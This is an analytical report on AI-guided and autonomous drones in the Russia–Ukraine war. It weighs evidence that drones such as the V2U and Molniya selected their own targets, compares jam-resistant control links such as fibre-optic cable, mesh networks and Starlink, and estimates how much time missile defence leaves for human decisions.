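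Even a low rate of false alarms can cause trouble when there are many more puddles than vehicles. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that its Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in drone video, but it gives no rate of false alarms. Suppose a system with the same detection rate scans an area with 10 vehicles and 1,000 puddles, and mistakes 1% of the puddles for vehicles. It would mark 7 vehicles and 10 puddles as targets. An operator who checked each target would lose a little time, but a drone that attacked one at random would be more likely to hit a puddle than a vehicle.

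On decoys, CSIS's study says AI picks up subtle signs that humans miss, but it also lists inflatable tanks and fake artillery among the things that confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims are probably true at different times, because developers retrain their models on new decoys and the enemy then changes the decoys. A patch tracker will follow an inflatable tank as closely as a real one, so its only defence against a decoy is the pilot's judgment before lock-on.

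### How many drones have it?

CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because NORDA alone had delivered more than 10,000 of its modules to drone makers by November.

The numbers then grew quickly, but from a very low base. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By the end of the year, NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules. That is less than 2% of the 3 million FPV drones expected that year, though NORDA is only one of many manufacturers. The New York Times reported in December that drones under full human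 control were still far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds.

Terminal guidance spread much further in 2026, from short-range FPV drones to fixed-wing drones that hunt supply vehicles as far as about 150 miles from the front, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Ukraine builds tens of thousands of these fixed-wing drones a year. Its Ministry of Defence says that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have such capabilities, with a human operator still making the final decision on the target and attack. But 70 systems could mean 70,000 drones or several million, and "AI-enabled" can also refer to navigation or target recognition. There is still no good public count of drones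 with terminal guidance.

Price is unlikely to limit the use of terminal guidance. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone in the $500 class that has AI terminal guidance and reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away. The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS looked at it. Adding a $100 module to a $500 drone raises the cost per launch by a fifth, so the module pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15% to just over 18%. An army can therefore have good reason to buy the module even if it doubts the 80% figure.

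## Has jamming produced weapons that choose their own targets?

Terminal guidance cannot help if jamming begins so far short of the target area that the pilot never sees a target to lock on to. The force can then either send the drone to a location that someone picked before launch or let the drone search for a target when it arrives.

Reports from Ukraine call both kinds of drone "autonomous", a word that covers at least three abilities. A drone may find its own way to coordinates that a person chose, by holding a course or by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. It may carry a picture of a building that a person chose and steer into whatever matches it. Or it may carry descriptions of classes of object, such as trucks or fuel tanks, and attack one that it finds. All of these drones look the same to people on the ground, but under the Pentagon's definition the machine selects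 the target only in the last case.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

This confusion predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator.

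The panel did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had picked its own target, or say that one had killed anyone while doing so. Many news reports still took the panel's account to describe the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone attacks only on an operator's command. Nobody seems to have published a flight log or recovered software that would show whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target.

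### The V2U

There is much better evidence about Russia's V2U, a small winged drone that carries up to 3 kg of explosive about 40 to 60 km. In the April CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

Part of the case that V2Us choose their own targets rests on their hardware. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had at least some contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and powerful enough to recognise objects in video. The software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a popular neural network for recognising objects.

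The other part is the V2U's behaviour. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting gathered vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If that account is right, the drones chose the target themselves, because nobody had sent them to that crowd. V2Us often fly in groups of six or seven with painted wings, and Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by these markings, though she says this is an inference.

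However, the attack on the crowd came months before the first known V2U without a modem, so an operator may have been watching through at least one of the seven drones. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Ukrainian military intelligence says that a pilot can also fly the V2U like an FPV drone. It is also unclear how anyone knew that the drones had left their route, since an observer on the ground would not know the planned route unless someone later recovered it from the memory of a drone that failed to explode.

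So the best evidence that a V2U chose a target and the best evidence that nobody was controlling it come from different versions of the drone. Bondar's "likely" still seems fair. Kohanets reported in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that Ukrainian military intelligence had described the V2U in June 2025 as able to search for and select targets. The agency was probably not confusing this with navigation, because it separately described how the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. If the drone could already recognise targets, removing its modem would leave the choice to the drone, at least when nobody had fixed a target before launch.

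The harm to civilians is harder to establish. Bondar writes that Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, but gives no number. The OECD incident database entry *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) says that V2Us have attacked groups of people, including at markets, but an AI wrote that summary, and it adds little evidence. When a different Russian drone killed three people in July 2026, Bondar called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a weapon, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Both of her statements can be true if the V2U's earlier victims survived, or if nobody documented their deaths well enough.

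Calibre Defence points out that both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles. It would not be surprising if a drone trained to attack vans attacked a market by mistake, since markets have many vans.

### A Molniya without an antenna

Unlike the fairly specialised V2U, the Molniya is a mass-produced winged drone made of foam and plywood. It reportedly cost about $300 at first, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. The usual version has simple terminal guidance that does not classify its target.

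On 1 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who was then advising Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya drone with no control antenna. It carried only a camera and a computer, and had attacked an important Ukrainian site. He had seen the same arrangement in the V2U and called it a bad sign, according to InternetUA's *«Це поганий знак»* (2026). He forecast a move toward fully autonomous navigation, target search and attack, but did not say that this drone had searched for a target.

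Ukrainian units near Zaporizhzhia had already shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Russia typically launched up to ten of them and that they "fly autonomously", which again describes only their flight and not how they select targets.

On 6 July, a group of about six Molniyas attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, summarised a New York Times investigation of the attack. None of the drones was transmitting. In the drone that struck the city, Ukrainian experts found a Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted contents. It held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and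 attack.

That code is the best public evidence so far that a Russian drone chose what to hit. The experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it was to pick its final target, probably a propane tank. It never reached a tank because, according to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded.

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". But a person chose the gas station. If the gas station counts as the target, the drone chose only which part of it to hit, much as a missile might aim for the engine of a tank that the missile's crew had selected, and American policy might class the drone as semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised along the way,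 it was an autonomous weapon. The code may show which description is right, but the published accounts don't. Either way, nobody was watching as the drone approached or could have turned it away from the people there.

### What can a wreck prove?

Outsiders rarely see a drone's instructions, so they have to infer them from what it carried and how it flew. Most individual findings have more than one plausible explanation.

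| Finding | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, modem or control cable | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off | Whether a person fixed the target before launch |
| No radio signals during the flight | The drone sent no video by radio | Whether it could still receive commands |
| A camera | The drone could use images | Whether it used them to navigate or to find targets |
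| A powerful computer | The drone could run recognition software | Which software it ran |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate without satellites | How it picked what to hit |
| Code for recognising types of target | The drone could find such objects | Whether it could attack one without approval |
| A departure from the planned route | The drone, or someone in contact with it, changed the plan | Which of them did so |

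A missing antenna therefore proves that nobody steered the drone by radio, but not that the drone chose its target, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Even a camera may be there only for navigation. *Russia adopts low-cost navigation workaround for Molniya attack drones* (Chang, 2026) describes Molniyas that carry an ordinary civilian compass and a camera system to read it, so they can hold course when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

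The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, sent no signals, and reportedly carried code for recognising targets. A designer who only wanted to hit a known address would have had little use for that code. Together, these findings suggest that the drones were probably meant to choose an object by themselves, though only within a site that a person had picked.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in showing how dangerous Russia's weapons are. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its product but could not tell what software they ran. An independent laboratory could learn more by running the recovered software on recorded video and checking whether it orders an attack without human input.

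### Shaheds over Kyiv

Even the meaning of "autonomous" is uncertain in the attacks on Kyiv of 2 December 2026. Russia struck the capital throughout the day with Shahed long-range attack drones, killing at least nine people and injuring 49. One strike near the National Opera damaged the German embassy.

Beskrestnov, by now an adviser to the president, wrote that Ukraine protects Kyiv with two electronic warfare "domes", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. One stops Shaheds from finding their targets by satellite navigation, and the other stops Russian operators from steering them by radio. He said the remaining Shaheds use an autonomous guidance system and hit the city practically "at random", but he did not say what the guidance system does.

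"At random" suggests navigation error. If the drones were programmed to find electrical transformers, for example, many would miss, but the hits should cluster around transformers. Drones that hold a course without an accurate position would be expected to scatter their hits. If a Shahed flying at 180 km/h loses satellite navigation 20 km from its target, it has 400 seconds left to fly. A 2 m/s crosswind that it cannot measure would carry it 800 m off course in that time, which in a city could put it in a different neighbourhood.

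Matching the camera's view to stored images should correct much of this drift, so either these Shaheds lack that ability or it works badly. Alternatively, they may choose targets from a class so broad, such as large buildings, that the result looks random. The public evidence cannot rule this out, but poor navigation is the simpler explanation.

If so, jamming made the Shaheds inaccurate and cut them off from their operators but did not stop them, so they endangered people wherever they came down instead of in the places Russia had aimed at. Letting operators steer the drones would make Kyiv safer only if those operators chose to spare civilians. In the Dnipropetrovsk region, Shaheds under live radio control attacked a bus carrying miners. Beskrestnov said that the operators had seen that the miners were civilians and had attacked deliberately, according to UNN's *Enemy drone operators deliberately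 attacked civilians*.

### Ukraine's rule and its tests

Ukraine says that a human makes the final decision. The Ministry of Defence's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's August 2026 article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* But the same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. The rules may cover only some weapons, or the ministry may not have turned them into a general policy.

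Most known Ukrainian drones do fit the rule. Dmytro Zhluktenko, the drone operator turned analyst whom CEPA quoted on satellite navigation, said in August that Ukraine's drones were not yet fully autonomous weapons, because an operator still makes the final choice of target. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (Бабич, 2026) reports this along with the ministry's statement that it can automate up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, with the operator only designating the target. This percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 5% can include the most important decision.

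Ukraine has also tested weapons that appear to break the rule. In July 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said full autonomy was a goal that would probably take years to reach, according to NV (2025). A year later, just after losing his post as defence minister, he told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that the tests were real strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, but that nobody had mass-produced the drone. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these strikes.

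Fedorov's statement is in one way better evidence than a Russian wreck. He had run the ministry whose rules prohibit such weapons, and he said outright that the drone chooses targets, so nobody has to infer it from a missing part. But he is not a neutral witness, because he favours replacing soldiers with machines wherever possible and named this kind of weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

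The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in a test in mid-2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten AI-controlled quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut in what they called "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

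If this is true, the drones chose their own targets in the fullest sense, and Ukraine used them about a year before anyone described the V2U. The attack would also be an extreme form of prior authorisation, because somebody chose the area and apparently set no limits on what the drones could attack inside it. But the claim comes from one man in the defence industry, who made it two years after the event. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) qualifies the claim with "if confirmed". Nobody watched the attack, so Kokhanovskyy's account of who died depends on what the later drones found.

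### What has changed since June 2025?

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. It had already described a Russian drone that selected targets and needed no operator's approval to strike. A Ukrainian expert had seen six of them on 18 May, with wings in different colours. The description closely matches the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month. It reportedly launched about 400 Lancets, a well-known and much more expensive attack drone, in September 2025. Either the institute set a high threshold for "at scale", or Russia kept up the V2U launch rate only briefly, or the estimate was too high.

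There were good reasons for scepticism then. The institute cited footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 m.

Since then, investigators have found V2Us with no means of communication, and target-recognition code in a far more common drone. Three civilians have died in an attack that investigators can describe in some detail, and a former Ukrainian defence minister has acknowledged his country's tests. The scale of use seems to have changed much less. According to Meduza, both armies still use machine vision at scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

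In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts denied that fully autonomous weapons exist. The article appeared after November 2025 but before the Zaporizhzhia attack made news. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was still missing. But a drone developer with the call sign Walrus said in the same article that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. They may disagree partly about whether an unreliable prototype counts. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, which would explain why an army that has such a weapon might leave it in testing.

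### How much of this is due to jamming?

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to remove the control link. Bondar notes that without its modem, the V2U has no control signal to jam. But a drone without a link needs to choose its own target only if nobody could choose one before launch. A drone can attack a gas station, which does not move, using good navigation and a stored picture. A truck may be anywhere along 20 km of road by the time the drone arrives, and if no operator can see it, the drone has to find it.

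Armies also have reasons unrelated to jamming for removing the operator. A drone that sends no signals is harder to detect. Walrus said that one person could direct strikes on several targets at once, a great advantage for an army short of soldiers. An unjammable link would not by itself protect operators from attack. When Fedorov set out his goal of full autonomy in 2025, his reason was that a Russian unit called Rubicon was hunting down Ukrainian drone operators.

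## Can the link to the operator be protected instead?

Both armies already use large numbers of drones with a link that cannot be jammed, a glass fibre thinner than fishing line that connects the drone to its pilot all the way to the target. Jamming forces a military toward autonomy only where it has no affordable fibre or radio link that works.

### Flying on a cable

Commands travel to the drone and video travels back as light inside the glass fibre, where radio noise can't reach them. The fibre unwinds in flight from a spool on the drone, so the drone lays it along the way instead of dragging the whole length along the ground. According to *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a guide for American soldiers, a fast drone can even lay cable through a forest without snagging.

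The cable also solves problems other than jamming. The pilot keeps a clear picture even when the drone is below the radio horizon, and can more easily tell an inflatable tank from a real one. Cable-guided drones don't interfere with each other's signals. The pilot can steer the drone, or turn it away, until the moment of impact.

A cable-guided drone can also land beside a road and wait while its pilot watches for a vehicle. A drone without a link could lie in ambush too, but it would have to choose its own target.

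Russia began using these drones in spring 2024, and Ukraine at first saw no need for them, according to CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields*. They appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Those troops depended on a single supply route, which Russian pilots could watch constantly (Sutea, 2026, *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*). Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025.

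Ukraine's army received 374,000 cable-guided drones through central contracts in 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*, 2026). That is about 12% of the 3 million FPV drones Ukraine expected that year. It fits an analyst's estimate that cable-guided drones made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). Monthly deliveries almost tripled in early 2026. By September, cable-guided drones were 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026).

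Russia's share is harder to establish. One Ukrainian drone operator put it at 90% in the Kharkiv combat area, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* says most Russian FPV drones now use cable, but its 60% figure applies only to certain key sectors. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave much lower figures, 24% for Russia and 32% for Ukraine.

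The figures for fibre supplies conflict too, so they don't settle the matter. Russia reportedly launches 10,000 FPV drones a day. If 60% of them carried 20 km of fibre, they would use 3.6 million km a month. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* says that Russia consumed nearly 60 million km in 2025, or 5 million km a month, which would be enough. But according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), Chinese cable exports to Russia peaked at about 720,000 km in November 2025, enough for only 36,000 such drones that month. The gap may arise because one cable can contain many fibres, or because customs officials record ready-wound spools separately.

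### Weight, snags and a shortage of glass

Most Ukrainian units fly cable-guided drones 15 to 25 km, though some spools now hold 50 km of cable. A spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives. The drones are also slower and harder to fly than ordinary FPV drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped*. Braszko adds that a long cable pulls on the drone like a sail, and that the cable may wrap around a tree or house and break if the drone circles it.

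Defenders can stop the drones with nets and shotguns, and some have tried a 150-metre fence of spinning barbed wire to catch the trailing fibres. They can also look for the crew, because the fibres glint in the sun and several leading back to the same hedge reveal a launch site.

The biggest problem with fibre may now be its price. According to Militarnyi, fibre for drones rose from $4–5 per km to $20, and sometimes $30, in early 2026. That raises the price of fibre for a 20 km flight from about $90 to at least $400, on a drone that may itself cost $500. Zhluktenko, the Ukrainian drone operator, said in May that a 50 km spool had gone from $300 to $2,500 and that soldiers were using fibre less. Standard telecom fibre rose much less, from $2.33 to $5.80 per km in about a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia forced to rely on Chinese optical fiber imports after Ukrainian strikes* (2026).

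Both armies depend on China for fibre, because Ukraine makes none and its drones knocked out Russia's only factory in spring 2025. They also compete for it with companies building AI data centres, which adds to the shortage. The shortage may last, because new plants for the glass that manufacturers draw into fibre take 18 to 24 months to build, according to the American Ceramic Society. Roy Gardiner, an analyst who follows the drone war, told 404 Media that scarcer fibre would speed up the move to at least partial autonomy.

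### Making radio harder to jam

Frequency hopping makes a jammer waste power. The pilot's radio and the drone change channel many times a second, in a secret order that they share. A jammer that can't predict the next channel has to spread its noise over all of them, which shrinks the area it protects.

Barajas and colleagues note that a jammer that listens for the signal and follows it can defeat any defence that works by moving to another frequency. Changing frequency faster gives the jammer less time to react, but live video takes up a lot of bandwidth, which makes the signal harder to hide.

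A directional antenna concentrates the pilot's signal on the drone. If it made the signal 100 times stronger in that direction, the 3 km bubble in the earlier example would shrink to about 300 m. Adding frequency hopping over 100 channels would shrink it to 30 m, or about one second of flight at 100 km/h.

Those figures are for a clear line of sight and a jammer that can't follow the hops. Still, they suggest that some drones were lost to jamming because they carried cheap radios. A defender can respond by increasing jamming power or by placing more jammers closer to likely targets. Hills also block the signal, even with both the antenna and frequency hopping.

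A relay drone can carry the signal around the hill. If it hovers 1 km from the attacking drone, its signal arrives 100 times as strong as the same transmission from a pilot 10 km away. But it needs a link and a battery of its own, and the defender can shoot it down. Russian units also use chains of relay stations on the ground, some only 2 km apart. A Ukrainian pilot told CEPA that it was "not easy to operate that way".

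### Russia loses Starlink and turns to mesh

Farther behind the front, Russia first connected drones through Ukraine's mobile phone network. Ukraine responded by finding and disabling SIM cards that moved at high speed, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026).

In late 2025, Russian units began fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The terminals point upward, so they pick up little noise from jammers on the ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes pilots using them in January 2026 to steer cheap Molniya drones into vehicles far behind the front, on a highway where strikes reached up to 100 km deep. A larger drone with a terminal reportedly had a range of up to 500 km.

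Ukraine cut this link without jamming it, by asking SpaceX to switch it off. SpaceX first made terminals shut down above 90 km/h, then cut off every unverified terminal in Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia finds alternative to Starlink*. A Ukrainian military spokesperson soon reported fewer FPV strikes on the Zaporizhzhia front. Ukraine faces the same risk, since SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, has previously restricted Ukrainian connections near Crimea.

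Russia then relied more on mesh networks, which it had begun installing on Shaheds months earlier. In a mesh network, every drone is also a relay. A command passes from one drone to the next until it reaches the right one, and video returns the same way. If a drone in the chain goes down, the others try to relay the signal by another route.

Beskrestnov says that operators can control Shaheds this way from up to 600 km away. That would take at least two relays, because a drone at an altitude of 2 km drops below the horizon of an operator's 2-metre antenna at about 190 km, and two drones at that altitude have a line of sight to each other only up to about 370 km. With low-power modems, the chain would probably need many more relays in practice.

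A defender can cut one drone off from a mesh network just by drowning out the signals at that drone's receiver. Euromaidan Press says that a defender has to jam every drone in the network, which may be true of shutting down the whole network. Jamming one drone is difficult while it is 2 km up with others nearby, but it should get easier as the drone dives toward a jammer and buildings start to block signals from its neighbours. In www1.ru's *Mesh Network Vulnerability for "Geran" Drones Revealed After Starlink Shutdown* (2026), a Russian military observer says that mesh modems work much less well on the ground.

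A mesh network also needs many drones in the air at once, and video from all of them can overload it. The Institute for the Study of War therefore doubted that mesh would let Russia carry out precise strikes as intensively as it had with Starlink.

Mesh networking preserved live control in at least some attacks. According to Beskrestnov, the Shaheds that hit a bus carrying miners on 1 February, killing at least 12 people, were flying on a mesh network.

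### Comparing the links

The cable price below is for 20 km at $20 per km. A Ukrainian drone maker quoted by Militarnyi put the price of a Starlink terminal at about $420.

| Link | How long the human stays in control | Range | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Until impact, unless the cable breaks | Usually 15–25 km, up to about 50 km | About $400 per flight, plus a smaller warhead | Snags, nets, guns, attacks on the crew, loss of supply |
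| Frequency hopping | Until the drone is close to a jammer | Same as ordinary radio | Better radios at both ends | Jammers that follow the signal, hills |
| Directional antenna | Until the drone is close to a jammer or out of sight | Longer than ordinary radio | An antenna that has to stay aimed at the drone | Stronger or closer jammers, hills |
| Relay drone | Often into the final dive | Tens of kilometres, including behind hills | A second drone and someone to manage it | Shooting down the relay, flat batteries |
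| Mesh network | Most of the flight, sometimes until impact | Reportedly up to 600 km | A modem on every drone and many drones aloft | Gaps in the chain, jamming near the target, too much data |
| Satellite | Potentially until impact | Hundreds of kilometres, where there is service | About $420 per drone for Starlink | The provider switching it off |

### When no link is practical

A drone attacking a refinery 1,000 km away is beyond the reach of any cable in use and the range claimed for mesh networks. A satellite could reach it, but only for a country that owns a suitable network or has permission from a company that does. Without a satellite link, a person can still choose the refinery before launch, but nobody can call off the attack afterwards.

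Protecting the link doesn't solve the shortage of pilots for swarms. Even with perfect links, fifty drones need fifty pilots if a person steers each one. If ten drones arrive together and each needs steering for the last 11 seconds, a single pilot has about one second per drone. One person could approve targets for several drones that steer themselves, but the more drones arrive at once, the less carefully that person can check each target. Cables don't reduce the number of pilots needed, and drones flying close together may tangle them.

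Under water, an operator would have to use sound instead of radio. Sound travels only about 1.5 km per second in water, so an operator 150 km from a submerged vehicle would wait more than three minutes for a reply. The connection also could not carry live video. Navies have long steered torpedoes through trailing wires, which can work over tens of kilometres. A vehicle that patrols for weeks would have to surface or raise an antenna to use radio, and this could reveal its position.

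### Why did both armies buy cable?

AI guidance was already on sale when cable-guided drones spread. NORDA Dynamics, one of many makers, had supplied about 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025. Ukraine's army received about seven times that many cable-guided drones during the year. The scale of these purchases shows that armies facing jamming had an alternative to autonomy at short range.

CEPA reported that cable-guided drones dominated while commanders waited for developers to refine AI guidance, so part of the drones' appeal was that they already worked. They also gave crews a clear view of the strike, which is useful in Ukraine, where units earn points toward new equipment for verified hits. The drones' popularity therefore doesn't show that commanders valued human judgment for its own sake.

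Price is a better test of how much units value the cable. In 2025 fibre for a 20 km flight cost about the same as a guidance module, so choosing cable cost little extra. By August 2026 the cheapest module from The Fourth Law cost $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), while the fibre cost about $400. Some deliveries in early 2026 came from contracts signed before prices rose. Such contracts are less likely to explain the National Guard's 70% in September, so at least some units seem to find a cable worth much more than a module.

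Armies can protect the link and also make their weapons more autonomous. According to The Strategist, new Russian Shaheds and Molniyas combine mesh networking with onboard target recognition, so an operator may be able to supervise the drone while the link lasts. Russia also stepped up its use of cable-guided Molniyas in November 2026, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Four months earlier, Molniyas with no link had attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia.

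## How much time does a missile attack leave for a human decision?

A better link does nothing for a crew defending its own ship, because what the crew lacks is time:

time to decide = (detection distance / missile speed) − time to track the missile and reach it with an interceptor

Even a powerful radar may detect a missile only at short range, because the curve of the earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves. The radar horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km away. The missile arrives 92 seconds later if it flies at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or 28 seconds later at 1,000 m/s.

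### Ten approvals or one

Suppose it takes 20 of those seconds to confirm that the echo is a missile and for the interceptor to fly out, leaving only the rest for a decision. Suppose also that one person takes 7 seconds to look at a track and approve a shot. Both figures are assumptions. Real delays vary, and navies keep most of them secret.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
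| Detection to impact | 92 s | 28 s |
| Left after the fixed delay of 20 s | 72 s | 8 s |
| Shots one person can approve at 7 s each | 10 | 1 |
| Left after a single approval for the whole salvo | 65 s | 1 s |

If twelve of the slower missiles arrive together, the person has time to approve fire at ten of them. If twelve of the faster ones arrive, there is time to approve fire at only one. A single decision to fire at the whole salvo takes 7 seconds whether it contains two missiles or twelve, so the person can approve fire at all of them in time. But the person no longer checks each track, so the same approval would cover an airliner that the radar had mistaken for a thirteenth missile.

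Against the faster missiles, the crew barely has time for even that single decision. If the fixed delay were two seconds longer, they would have to give authorisation before the missiles came over the horizon.

A navy can also gain time by putting a radar on an aircraft. At 3,000 m, the radar would detect the same missile from about 235 km away. That leaves 13 minutes at the lower speed, enough for one person to approve 109 shots, and almost 4 minutes at the higher speed, enough for 30. The navy would have to keep an aircraft in the air and carry interceptors that can hit targets beyond the ship's horizon. More cheaply, three people could share the tracks and approve three times as many shots. Speed, like jamming, forces a military toward autonomy only where the alternatives are unavailable or too expensive.

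### Who controls an automatic defence?

Four well-known systems handle this problem in similar ways. Phalanx is the ship's gun described earlier. Aegis connects a warship's radar to its long-range interceptors, Patriot defends places on land against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome defends towns against short-range rockets. The division of work below is simplified because the exact rules are secret and differ between countries.

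| System | Who switches on automatic mode | Who sets the limits | What the machine then does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | A console operator, on the captain's authority | Designers and crew, mainly by speed, range and heading | Searches, tracks, fires and corrects its aim | The operator |
| Aegis | The captain or an officer acting for the captain | The captain, in rules that the crew loads beforehand | Matches tracks to the rules and launches interceptors | The crew in the ship's combat centre |
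| Patriot | The battery's crew, under orders from higher command | Higher command and the crew | Classifies and ranks tracks, then launches | The crew at the console |
| Iron Dome | The battery's crew | Commanders, by choosing the areas to protect | Predicts where each rocket will land and picks those worth intercepting | The crew |

Aegis is the best example of how much a person can decide beforehand. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes its modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In some modes people approve the shots, but in the most automatic one Aegis fires at anything that fits the rules the captain has activated, unless somebody stops it. The rules can be narrow, for example covering only fast, low objects that approach from one direction. Activating such a rule for an hour is a much more specific decision than just letting the computer fight.

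Iron Dome does not fire at rockets that will land in open ground, a choice that a person could hardly make in time. In *Golden Dome*, a 2026 seminar talk, the physicist Frederick Lamb estimates that the system engages about half of the rockets and hits 80 to 90% of those, and concludes that it stops only about 40% of all rockets. That figure is correct but makes the system look worse than it is, because many of the other rockets were going to miss anyway. Published accounts differ on whether a soldier normally approves each interception or only supervises.

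Documented times are often shorter than the 92 seconds in the example:

- Israel's civil defence authorities have given residents of Sderot, next to Gaza, about 15 seconds to reach shelter, and those of Tel Aviv about 90.
- In 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a captain in the Red Sea had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a Houthi ballistic missile.
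- In January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile away. At 300 m/s, it was five seconds from the ship.
- A British inquiry found that a Patriot crew had about a minute in 2003 before it shot down a British Tornado jet by mistake, which is the known risk of such systems.

If each approval takes 7 seconds, Cooper's captain could make one decision, or perhaps two. The Gravely's crew could not have made any at that stage. Phalanx has an effective range of about 2,000 m, but guns of this type usually destroy a missile only within about 500 m. A missile crosses the 1,500 m between those distances in 5 seconds at 300 m/s, or 1.5 seconds at 1,000 m/s. For Phalanx to work, the crew therefore has to switch on its automatic mode before the missile is in range.

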